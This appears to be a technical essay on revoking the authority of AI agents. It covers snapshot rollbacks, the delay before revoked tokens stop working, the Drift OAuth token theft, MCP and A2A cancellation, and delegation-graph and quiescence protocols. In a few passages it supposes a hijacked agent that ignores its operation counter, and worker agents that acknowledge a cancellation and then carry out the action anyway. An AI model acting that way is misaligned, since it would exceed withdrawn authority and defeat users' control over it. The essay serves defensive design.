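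HashiCorp's Vault software stores an organization's passwords and keys and issues tokens for using them. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2024 bug report in which someone used a single-use token to create a snapshot of Vault's database. When the snapshot was restored, the token reappeared and nobody could revoke it, probably because Vault had copied its database while the token was still in use, so the copy didn't show it as spent. Vault wouldn't necessarily accept the token again, but the record of its use was gone.

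Restoring a snapshot replaces all of Vault's current data. HashiCorp tells operators that this includes the temporary administrator's token they create for the restore. In a forum post, *Performing restore from snapshot invalidates existing auto-unseal recovery keys*, a user describes logging in with such a token, restoring a snapshot and then being denied access when using the same token.

Restoring an old snapshot can also cancel credentials that are still in use. Vault can create database passwords that stay valid as long as applications keep renewing them. According to a reply in another forum thread, *What is a snapshot*, a new copy of Vault restored from an older snapshot has no record of the recent renewals. It may treat the passwords as expired, connect to the live database and delete them while applications are still using them. HashiCorp's *Restore a Vault snapshot* therefore instructs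 operators to run test restores on an isolated network.

The same reasoning applies to any issuer that loses its recent records:

| What happened after the backup | What the restored issuer may do |
|---|---|
| The issuer created a token | Refuse it |
| An application renewed a credential | Treat it as expired |
| An agent used a single-use token | Accept it again |
| The user revoked a token | Accept it |
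| An agent used up an approval | Issue new authority for it |

The first two mistakes stop someone from working, so people will probably notice them quickly. The other three let an agent do more than the user allowed, through requests that each look normal.

### Bringing the issuer up to date

CapLease's guarantees rely on its ledger never going back to an earlier state. Suppose the agent pays the rent at 9:10, and an operator then restores a backup from 9:00. The consequences depend on when the user approved the payment.

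| | Approved at 8:50 | Approved at 9:05 |
|---|---|---|
| What the restored ledger contains | The approval, with a free slot | No record of the approval |
| Key for a repeated request | The same as before | Different, if the new record gets a new identifier |
| What the bank does | Returns the first result | Pays another $500 |

In the first case, the ledger wrongly allows a second attempt, but the bank recognizes the key if the key is still on file. In the second case, the agent can present the user's genuine confirmation to an issuer that has never received it, and neither the issuer nor the bank has reason to refuse.

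The best protection is to avoid losing the records. The issuer can copy every change to a separate machine before acting on it. After a failure, the operator loads the backup, applies all the later changes and only then lets the issuer create tokens. Waiting for the second machine makes each approval slower. Copying changes a few seconds late is faster, but a failure can then lose the last few seconds of records, which may include a payment.

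The issuer also needs a way to detect that its database has been restored to an earlier state. It can number its changes and keep the latest number outside the database and its backups, so that a restore doesn't roll it back too. If the database comes back at change 8,000 and the separate counter is at 8,450, the issuer should refuse to create tokens until somebody recovers the missing 450 changes. CapLease allows another check, because its authenticated object contains the identifier of its ledger record. If an agent presents a genuine object and the ledger has no such record, the ledger has probably lost some of its history.

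Sometimes the missing changes cannot be recovered. If the issuer's tokens last five minutes, it can then refuse all requests for five minutes after the failure, by which time every token whose record of use was lost will have expired. The custodian in Yu and colleagues' protocol could do much the same, because an old list of fresh values could make used values look unused only until they time out.

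Approvals usually need to last longer than tokens. If an approval is valid for a day, waiting for it to expire after a restore means a day without payments. The issuer could instead cancel every approval that might have been used since the backup and ask the users to confirm again. It would need to show them the bank's own list of recent payments, because the restored ledger would not show which payments had gone through since the backup.

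## How much can happen between revocation and its effect?

An issuer with intact records can mark a token as revoked almost instantly, but a bank may keep accepting the token for much longer. The bank might never ask the issuer about it, or might rely on an old answer. For the user, the delay runs from her decision to withdraw the authority to the last request the bank accepts, and a fast agent can do a lot in that time.

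### Calls per second times seconds left

Suppose the bank checks only a token's signature and expiry time. The issuer revokes the token at time t_r, the token expires at t_e, and the agent makes v calls per second. The bank accepts calls until t_e, so the number of unauthorized calls is at most:

```
N = v * (t_e - t_r)
```

The worst case is a revocation just after the issuer creates the token. An agent that makes ten calls a second with a five-minute token could then make 10 × 300 = 3,000 calls after the revocation. If the revocation comes at a random moment in the token's life, the average is 1,500. A person who clicks once every ten seconds could make only 30 requests in the full five minutes.

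The speed, v, has to include calls from everyone with a copy of the token. Four helpers that share one token and each make ten calls a second could make 12,000 calls in five minutes. A rate limit of two calls a second at the bank would reduce the total to 600. The remaining life can also be longer than it looks if the agent still has a working refresh token.

The formula gives the number of calls, not their effects. A single call can delete a database, while 3,000 requests for a weather forecast may harm nobody.

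### Deleted keys that still work

Revocation can take effect slowly even when a service checks a central record, because large companies keep many copies of that record. Aikido Security (2026) found that some of Google's servers kept accepting API keys after their owner had deleted them. In each of ten trials, the researchers created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until several minutes had passed without a valid response. The longest delay was 23 minutes and the median was about 16, according to Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes*. PPC Land reports that the shortest was about 8 minutes.

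Ten calls a second for 23 minutes is 13,800 attempts. Fewer would succeed, since some servers rejected the deleted key within seconds. Google told users in its console that a deleted key no longer worked, but gave them no way to find out when it actually stopped working. Google first closed the report as "won't fix", then reopened it on 22 May 2026 as an urgent bug, so the delay may have changed since.

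### Four ways to limit the calls

In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026), an engineer at Okta, applies an idea from chip design to tokens. Processors save time by keeping local copies of data from memory, and a copy goes out of date when another processor changes the original. Parakhin treats a token as a copy of a permission and revocation as a change to the original. He simulated four ways of dealing with outdated copies. In the fastest scenario, one agent made 100 calls per tick of a simulated clock, and the issuer revoked its credential at tick 0.

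| Method | Setting | Unauthorized calls |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer pushes the revocation to the agent | The message takes 5 ticks | 500 |
| The token expires | It lasts 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| The agent checks periodically | Every 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| The agent checks after every n operations | n = 50 | 50 |

Parakhin ran each method ten times and got the same count every time, because nothing in this scenario was random. The results confirm the multiplication but are little evidence of how real systems behave. Parakhin predicts 2,400 calls for periodic checking by adding a one-tick network delay to the 23-tick interval, which is inconsistent with the scenario's listed delay of five ticks. A five-tick delay would raise the limit to 2,800.

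The last row follows from a theorem about credentials that each allow n operations. If the agent has already used k of those operations when the issuer revokes the credential, it can carry out at most n − k more before it has to ask for a new credential, which the issuer refuses. That is never more than n, however fast the agent works. The limit applies to each credential separately, so an agent with five of them could carry out up to 5n operations after revocation.

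Counting operations isn't always the best method. If a tick is one second, the push message in Parakhin's scenario takes five seconds, which is slow for a network. A message that took 50 milliseconds would allow only five calls, a tenth of the 50 that counting allows. In another scenario, a group of slower banking agents made about 15 unauthorized calls with push, 30 with expiry, 32 with counting and 35 with periodic checking. Expiry did well partly because the tokens had only 20 of their 120 ticks left when they were revoked.

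### Who counts to fifty

In the program that Parakhin describes, the agent keeps the count and asks the issuer for a new credential when the count runs out. A hijacked agent could ignore the count, though, and if the bank accepts the token until it expires, the limit goes back to the agent's speed multiplied by the token's remaining life. The theorem therefore holds only if the agent can't change the counter. The bank could keep the counter, but all its servers would have to share it, just as they have to share a list of used tokens.

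A limit on operations doesn't limit time. With a limit of 50 operations, an agent that makes one call an hour could keep using a revoked credential for two days. A credential should probably also have an expiry time, so that the agent is stopped by whichever limit it reaches first.

Parakhin puts the method's overhead at 2% when n is 50, since one call in 50 requires a check. Measured in time, the overhead can be much larger. At 100 calls per tick, the agent uses up its credential in half a tick. If renewal then takes a whole tick, as Parakhin assumes, the agent spends two-thirds of its time waiting. It could request the next credential early, but it might then have two when the revocation comes, which would allow almost 100 more calls.

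The simulation also leaves out what the calls do. Parakhin acknowledges that a hijacked agent could choose the 50 most damaging operations. He tested no more than ten agents and didn't simulate a network failure or two inconsistent copies of the issuer.

### Asking the issuer every time

Introspection, in which the bank asks the issuer about a token before acting, can reduce the delay to almost nothing if the issuer's records are up to date. The only calls that can still take effect after revocation are those that had already passed the check. If a call takes effect 50 milliseconds after its check and the agent sends one request at a time, at most one call gets through. A second check at the commit point can stop that call as well.

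This requires the bank to do a lookup with the issuer on every call. Suppose a call normally takes 100 milliseconds, so an agent can make ten a second. If the lookup adds 20 milliseconds, the agent slows to about eight calls a second, which few users would notice. The burden on the issuer is greater, because a thousand such agents would generate more than 8,000 lookups a second.

The loss of availability is harder to avoid. If the bank and the issuer each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both are working about 99.8% of the time. Over a 30-day month, the agent's expected downtime doubles from 43 minutes to 86.

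The bank can reduce the load by reusing each answer for ten seconds. An agent making ten calls a second then needs one lookup per hundred calls, but it could make up to a hundred calls after its token is revoked. The bank could also use the last answer during a short outage, but it would have to decide for how long.

### When the issuer doesn't answer

A bank that can't check a request can either accept it (*fail open*) or refuse it (*fail closed*). Failing open keeps honest agents working, but it also lets a revoked token work, at least until it expires.

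In Parakhin's study, the effect of an outage depends on the revocation method. An agent with a limit of 50 operations can use whatever remains and then has to stop, which takes at most five seconds at ten calls a second. An agent with a five-minute token can continue for up to five minutes. Push is the least reliable method because the revocation can't reach an agent that has lost its connection. Parakhin notes that an issuer waiting for the agent's acknowledgement may then hang or fail open.

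Whether failing closed is worthwhile depends on how much harm comes from accepting a revoked token and how much from refusing a valid one. Suppose one in every 10,000 tokens in use has been revoked. During an outage, a bank that fails closed turns away 9,999 legitimate agents for every one that it should refuse. That makes sense only if the agent with the revoked token could do more than 9,999 times as much harm as a typical delay. An agent that can empty an account or publish a company's code might do that much harm, but one that can only read opening hours almost certainly couldn't.

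This calculation is based on an accidental outage. But an attacker with a revoked token has a reason to cut the bank off from the issuer, and if he can, revoked tokens will be much more common during outages than at other times. This is a strong reason to fail closed on payments and deletions even when revocations are rare.

Failing open for every read-only action would be a mistake. A user can look at her calendar a second time without harm, but nobody can take back a copy of a customer database. The bank could instead set a limit for each kind of action, so that during an outage an agent can still check a balance but can't export a year of statements.

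### Twelve days of stolen tokens

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. In 2025, thieves used its OAuth tokens to copy data from those companies' accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records. The chatbot itself did not misuse the tokens. Drift's owner, Salesloft, reports on its *Trust Center* security page that the thieves had access to Salesloft's code repositories between March and June. They later got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens.

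| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 August | First known use of the tokens at Salesforce |
| 9 August | The thieves use other Drift tokens to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 17 August | They copy the text of Cloudflare's support cases |
| 18 August | Last known theft from Salesforce |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens |
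| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 28 August | Google reports that it has revoked the email tokens |

Most of these dates come from *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the report by Google's investigators. The tokens worked at Salesforce for at least 12 days after their first known misuse. Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, puts the number in the hundreds.

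The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) says that revoking the tokens ended the thieves' access to Salesforce through the Drift app. But this came too late for Cloudflare. The thieves first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days finding out what it contained. On 17 August they ran a bulk export from 11:11:56 to 11:15:18. Salesloft revoked the tokens three days later, so that data would have been lost even if the revocation took effect instantly.

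The export took 3 minutes and 22 seconds, so a five-minute token could have lasted through it. A 50-operation limit might not have prevented it either, because Cloudflare's detailed timeline lists only about 20 logins and requests to Salesforce over the whole period. And if the thieves had working refresh tokens, they could have replaced each access token as it expired, since an issuer that doesn't know about a theft has no reason to refuse a renewal.

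The delay before anyone decided to revoke the tokens therefore allowed far more damage than the delay afterwards. At ten calls a second, an agent can make about 10 million calls in 12 days, and another five minutes before the revocation took effect would add only 3,000. But when a user watches her agent start deleting files and revokes its token immediately, nearly all the damage happens while the revocation is on its way to the service.

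Salesloft also had to find out which tokens to revoke. Its first notice said the problem didn't affect customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce. Elastic, a software company, later found that its Salesforce account was untouched but the theft had exposed one of its email accounts through Drift's email connection. The first notice also asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce without telling them that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Customers who read it had little reason to check whether their data had been stolen.

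Salesloft later replaced the keys that identified Drift to other services, which invalidated the affected OAuth tokens. It couldn't invalidate API keys that customers had created at other companies and given to Drift, so it told customers to revoke those themselves. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text of its support cases and replaced them all, although it saw no sign of misuse.

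## Does revocation reach delegated and queued work?

Revoking a token stops requests that present it, but an agent may already have started work that no longer needs the token. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how a task can still take effect after the user has cancelled it, revoked the token and seen the agent's process exit.

In a version of their example, a company's sales and training departments share a remote worker, an agent that books venues. The sales department's agent reserves a hotel hall for $2,000 and puts a message in the worker's queue to confirm the booking. The department then cancels the event. The worker's software acknowledges the cancellation, the issuer revokes the sales agent's token, and that agent's process stops. An hour later, the worker reaches the queued message and confirms the hall.

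Other kinds of work can outlast a token too:

| What the agent leaves behind | Why it can continue |
|---|---|
| A token derived from the first one | Token exchange creates a separate token, which may stay valid |
| A message in a queue | The queue accepted it while the agent still had authority |
| A scheduled job or a callback | A timer or an outside event starts it without the agent |
| A reservation | The service may complete it without checking the original token again |
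| An operation that a service has accepted | The service may need no further permission to finish it |

### Cancellation is only a request

Under Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), an agent's software cancels an ordinary web request by closing the connection. The server should then stop work and send no response, but it may ignore the cancellation if it has already finished or if the request can't be cancelled. The server must also treat a lost connection as a cancellation, so a network fault can cancel something the user still wants.

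These rules can cause trouble with payments. The agent's software should set a time limit for every request and cancel the request when time runs out. But if the bank has already paid by then, the agent gets no receipt, which is how the duplicate $500 transfer began.

Longer jobs can run as Model Context Protocol (MCP) *tasks*, which continue even if the agent disconnects. The agent's software can send `tasks/cancel` at any time, but MCP's *Tasks* guide explains that the server only has to acknowledge the request, not stop the work. In MCP's software kit for C#, the running tool receives the cancellation as a signal, and the work stops early only if the tool is written to respond to it.

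Under the Model Context Protocol specification for tasks, a task's status may still be `working` after the server acknowledges the cancellation, and may later change to `completed`. The specification also lets the agent's software delete everything it has stored about a task as soon as it sends the cancellation. If the software does this, the sales department may have no easy way to find out whether the worker booked the hall.

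In the November 2025 version of MCP (Model Context Protocol, 2025), cancelling a task returned its final state, but the reply is now empty. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that the July 2026 revision moved tasks into a separate extension and dropped the `tasks/list` method. An agent that has lost a task's identifier therefore appears to have no standard way to find the task and cancel it.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents pass tasks to one another, also treats cancellation as an attempt. Version 1.0 has a `CancelTask` operation, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Google Cloud's *Method* documentation for cancelling an A2A task tells callers to expect no further updates if the agent supports cancellation. But a lack of updates doesn't prove that the work has stopped. A copy of the A2A specification from General Intelligence Systems includes a `TaskNotCancelableError`,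 so the caller can at least get a clear answer when a task can't be cancelled.

Even a status of "canceled" may not mean that the worker stopped. A small A2A library documented by Coding Crashkurse waits 60 seconds by default for a worker to cooperate, then marks the task as canceled even if the worker has not stopped.

According to the *CancelTask* documentation from Anduril, a defense company, its task-assignment system immediately cancels a task it hasn't yet sent to an agent. Once the system has sent the task, the agent decides whether cancellation is possible and must give a reason if it isn't.

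### What revocation can do at each stage

The effect of revocation depends on how far the work has got:

| State of the hall booking | What revocation can do | What someone may still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Not begun | Prevent it, if the queue, worker or hotel checks the sales department's current authority | Remove the message from the queue |
| Outcome unknown | Prevent further attempts | Ask the hotel whether the first attempt worked |
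| Completed | Prevent further bookings | Cancel the booking or ask for a refund |

The unknown outcome is the hardest to handle. If the worker sent the confirmation just before the revocation, the company should treat the $2,000 like a prepared slot in CapLease and keep it set aside until the hotel gives a definite answer.

Revocation can also make it harder to find out what happened. If the sales agent's token was the company's only means of looking up bookings, revoking it means the company can no longer check bookings or make them through the agent. An administrator should therefore have separate access for checking and undoing the agent's actions. Zhu and Wang treat undoing a completed action as a new task that needs its own authority.

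### Which agents should lose authority

Agents often share helpers, so withdrawing one delegation shouldn't always stop everything that came after it. Suppose the booking worker uses a payment helper run by another company:

```
A (sales)     -->  C (booking worker)  -->  D (payment helper)
B (training)  -->  C
```

A and B are *roots*, where authority starts. If sales withdraws its delegation to the worker, training should still be able to use it, as Redell's chains of links would have allowed.

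Other rules are possible, and Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues published a classification of revocations in 2001. A company that finds the worker has been stealing would want to remove all the worker's authority, whoever granted it, while a department that has finished its project would not want to remove authority that others granted.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, address the second situation. They assume that one valid chain of delegations from any root is enough to give an agent authority. If G is the whole graph and someone withdraws delegation e, the agents that should lose authority are:

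```
T(e) = reach(G) minus reach(G without e)
```

Here, `reach` is the set of agents that a valid chain connects to a root. An agent belongs to T(e) exactly when every chain from a root to that agent includes the delegation e. Software can compute T(e) by searching the graph twice, once with e and once without it.

A simpler method, the *full cascade*, removes the worker and every agent after it. Another, the *local cascade*, does the same but stops at the company's boundary, so it doesn't reach the payment helper.

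| Delegation withdrawn | Who should lose authority | Full cascade | Local cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | Nobody | C and D | C |
| A to C and B to C | C and D | C and D | C |

In the top row, both cascades interrupt the training department's work. In the bottom row, the local cascade lets the payment helper keep its authority after every source of that authority is gone.

Software can also get the bottom row wrong with the correct formula if it checks each withdrawal separately. Removing only A to C affects nobody because B to C remains, and removing only B to C affects nobody because A to C remains. Combining these results suggests that nobody loses authority, although C and D no longer have any. Liu and colleagues tested this method on 39,991 sets of withdrawals in random graphs, and it missed at least one affected agent in about 21% of cases. Removing all the withdrawn delegations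 from the graph before searching it avoids the mistake.

A service also needs to check that the graph is complete, because someone could hide the delegation from B to C and make the worker appear to have lost all authority. In VERA, the operator of each agent signs a full list of the delegations that the agent has accepted. The service can check this list and the signed delegations without contacting a central authority. In one test, the service rejected all 40 proofs that left out a surviving delegation. Checking a proof for 1,000 agents took about 230 milliseconds, but a service has to do this only when it receives a revocation, not on every request.

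### Shared agents in practice

Liu and colleagues also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input on LangGraph, 20 times each. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent received authority from more than one other agent. They then withdrew one delegation in 320 cases where the receiving agent had another valid source of authority. VERA kept the agent's authority in all 320 cases, whereas a full cascade removed it every time.

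The 320-to-0 result follows from the definition of the correct answer. The 20 repetitions used the same fixed workflows, so they add little information about how often agents share helpers. The figure of 13 in 25 is more useful, but it describes workflows the researchers built themselves.

They also examined 28 LangGraph applications by other developers and extracted 47 graphs, 31 of which contained a step with more than one predecessor. This suggests that shared steps are common. It is weaker evidence about delegation, because a graph can connect two steps that run in sequence even if the first gives no authority to the second.

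VERA's formula doesn't cover every policy. If the worker needs approval from both sales and training, losing either should stop it, but the calculation above would wrongly let it continue. VERA also relies on other software to deliver revocations.

Even if a revocation check returns the correct answer immediately, the sales department's message stays in the queue. The worker still has authority from the training department, so a service that checks only whether the worker is authorized would accept the hotel booking.

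### Closing down one root

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol for the remaining work. It aims for *root-scoped quiescence*, a state in which one root's withdrawn authority can't cause any new action at a declared list of services, and every relevant action those services accepted earlier is accounted for. Work under other roots can continue.

The protocol gives each root a numbered period of authority, called an *epoch*. To shut down the sales department's authority, it does the following:

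1. The issuer closes the old epoch and permanently records the change. From then on, nobody can obtain or pass on new authority under it. In the same step, the issuer fixes the list of services involved and the list of messages already in transit.
2. Each executing service installs a *barrier*. After that point, it refuses any action that relies on the old epoch.
3. The system accounts for all the work that depended on the old epoch. Each item must have ended, been accepted before the barrier, or moved to another valid root.
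4. The system matches every message in transit with exactly one outcome: the recipient accepted it, a barrier rejected it, or it expired.
5. A verifier checks the evidence and returns a verdict.

The issuer and the services can't all change at the same instant, so there is a gap between closing the epoch and installing the barriers. Suppose the worker's queue contains one message to confirm the hall and another to order catering from the hotel:

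| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The issuer closes the old epoch | Sales can't delegate any more work, but both messages remain |
| 10:01 | The worker confirms the hall | The hotel accepts, because it has no barrier yet |
| 10:02 | The hotel installs its barrier | It then issues a receipt for the 10:01 booking |
| 10:03 | The worker orders catering | The hotel refuses |

The hotel decides whether each request came before or after its own barrier, so its clock doesn't have to agree with the issuer's. Once everything else is accounted for, the verifier can declare the sales department's old authority quiescent, meaning that it can't cause anything further. This doesn't reverse what the authority already did, so the company still has a hall it doesn't want.

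If training had also approved this booking, the system could move it to training's authority. It would have to make the move in one indivisible step, keep the operation the same and check that training's approval was still current. The worker can't just change the booking's label from "sales" to "training", because the booking would still rely on the withdrawn authority. The system couldn't move a booking that needed both departments' approval.

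The protocol tracks messages because accurate reports from each service can still miss a message in transit. The sales agent's service might report that it has nothing left to send while a message is on its way to the worker, and the worker might report an empty queue just before the message arrives. The booking can still happen after both reports. Comparing the number of messages sent and received isn't enough, since a duplicate of one message could hide the loss of another. The protocol therefore gives each message its own identifier.

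### Three possible verdicts

The verifier returns *quiescent* only if it has complete evidence from every service on the list. It returns *not quiescent* if it finds something that can still act, such as an unhandled message. If it finds nothing that can still act but some evidence is missing or contradictory, it returns *indeterminate*. Waiting longer doesn't change either of these last two results to *quiescent*.

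An indeterminate verdict may never be resolved. If the hotel has no barrier and no reliable way to report what it has accepted, the company can't tell whether a booking failed or the hotel will complete it tomorrow. Zhu and Wang point out that an MCP or A2A task status, like an OAuth revocation, supplies only part of the evidence the protocol needs. With most of today's services, "indeterminate" would probably be the usual verdict, though that is still more informative than a "canceled" label that appears when a timer runs out.

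### Seventeen cases on one machine

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol with 17 cases. In the most informative ones, a worker scheduled an action, acknowledged a later cancellation, and then attempted the action anyway.

| Control | Late actions accepted |
|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 of 2 |
| Issuer closes the old epoch | 1 of 1 |
| Issuer closes the old epoch and the service installs a barrier | 0 of 2 |

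The worker behaved the same way each time, so the difference came from the barrier. The service also refused a late action after a restart, and another late action from a process that had opened the records before the shutdown.

All 17 cases produced the expected outcomes, and a separately written checker agreed with every result. The checker also rejected all 44 deliberately corrupted records. The researchers had recalculated the records' hashes after changing them, so the checker had to detect inconsistencies in the events themselves, such as a message that appeared to have been sent after the old epoch closed.

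These tests are small and artificial. The worker was a real process, but it sent requests only to local software that simulated the services, and its actions were harmless entries in a file. The same two researchers wrote the protocol, chose the expected outcomes and created the corrupted records. The results show that the program follows the design in these cases, but not how often it would succeed with real hotels or banks.

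The researchers also prove that, under nine assumptions, the protocol never wrongly declares quiescence. The hardest assumption to meet may be that the list covers every service and queue the old authority could reach. If the sales agent had also set up a scheduled job that nobody listed, the verifier could declare quiescence and the job could still run.

### Revoking a whole organization's tokens

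In practice, revocation tools usually act on credentials, and often on only some of them. Buildkite, a company that runs automated software builds and tests, lets an administrator revoke an organization's existing OAuth access and refresh tokens during a suspected security incident. This covers connections through its command-line program and remote MCP server. Integrations using these tokens stop working until someone reauthorizes them.

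Buildkite's *Revoke OAuth access for your organization* also lists what the control leaves alone:

- personal API access tokens
- agent tokens, which belong to the programs that run builds and aren't specifically for AI agents
- browser sessions
- OAuth tokens issued without refresh tokens
- access to other organizations
- new authorizations that users give after the administrator confirms the revocation

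An AI agent with a personal API token could therefore keep working after an administrator revoked "OAuth access" for the whole organization. A user who reconnected a compromised integration too early could also give it a new token. The published list tells the administrator what else to check. The administrator would still have to look for builds started with a revoked token, since revoking a token and cancelling a build are separate operations.

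Government guidance has also concentrated on tokens. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) contains draft recommendations from the US standards agency NIST for federal agencies and cloud providers. NIST published the draft on 22 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. In its summary, KPMG encourages organizations to review how they check tokens and to settle responsibilities with their cloud providers before the final version. It also says guidance for AI agents will follow.

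Łaskawiec (2026), in *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis*, compared the draft with Keycloak, a widely used open-source login system, and noted that the draft suggests a way to revoke specific tokens. An administrator could then disable the sales agent's token without logging out the training department, but the hotel booking would still be in the worker's queue.
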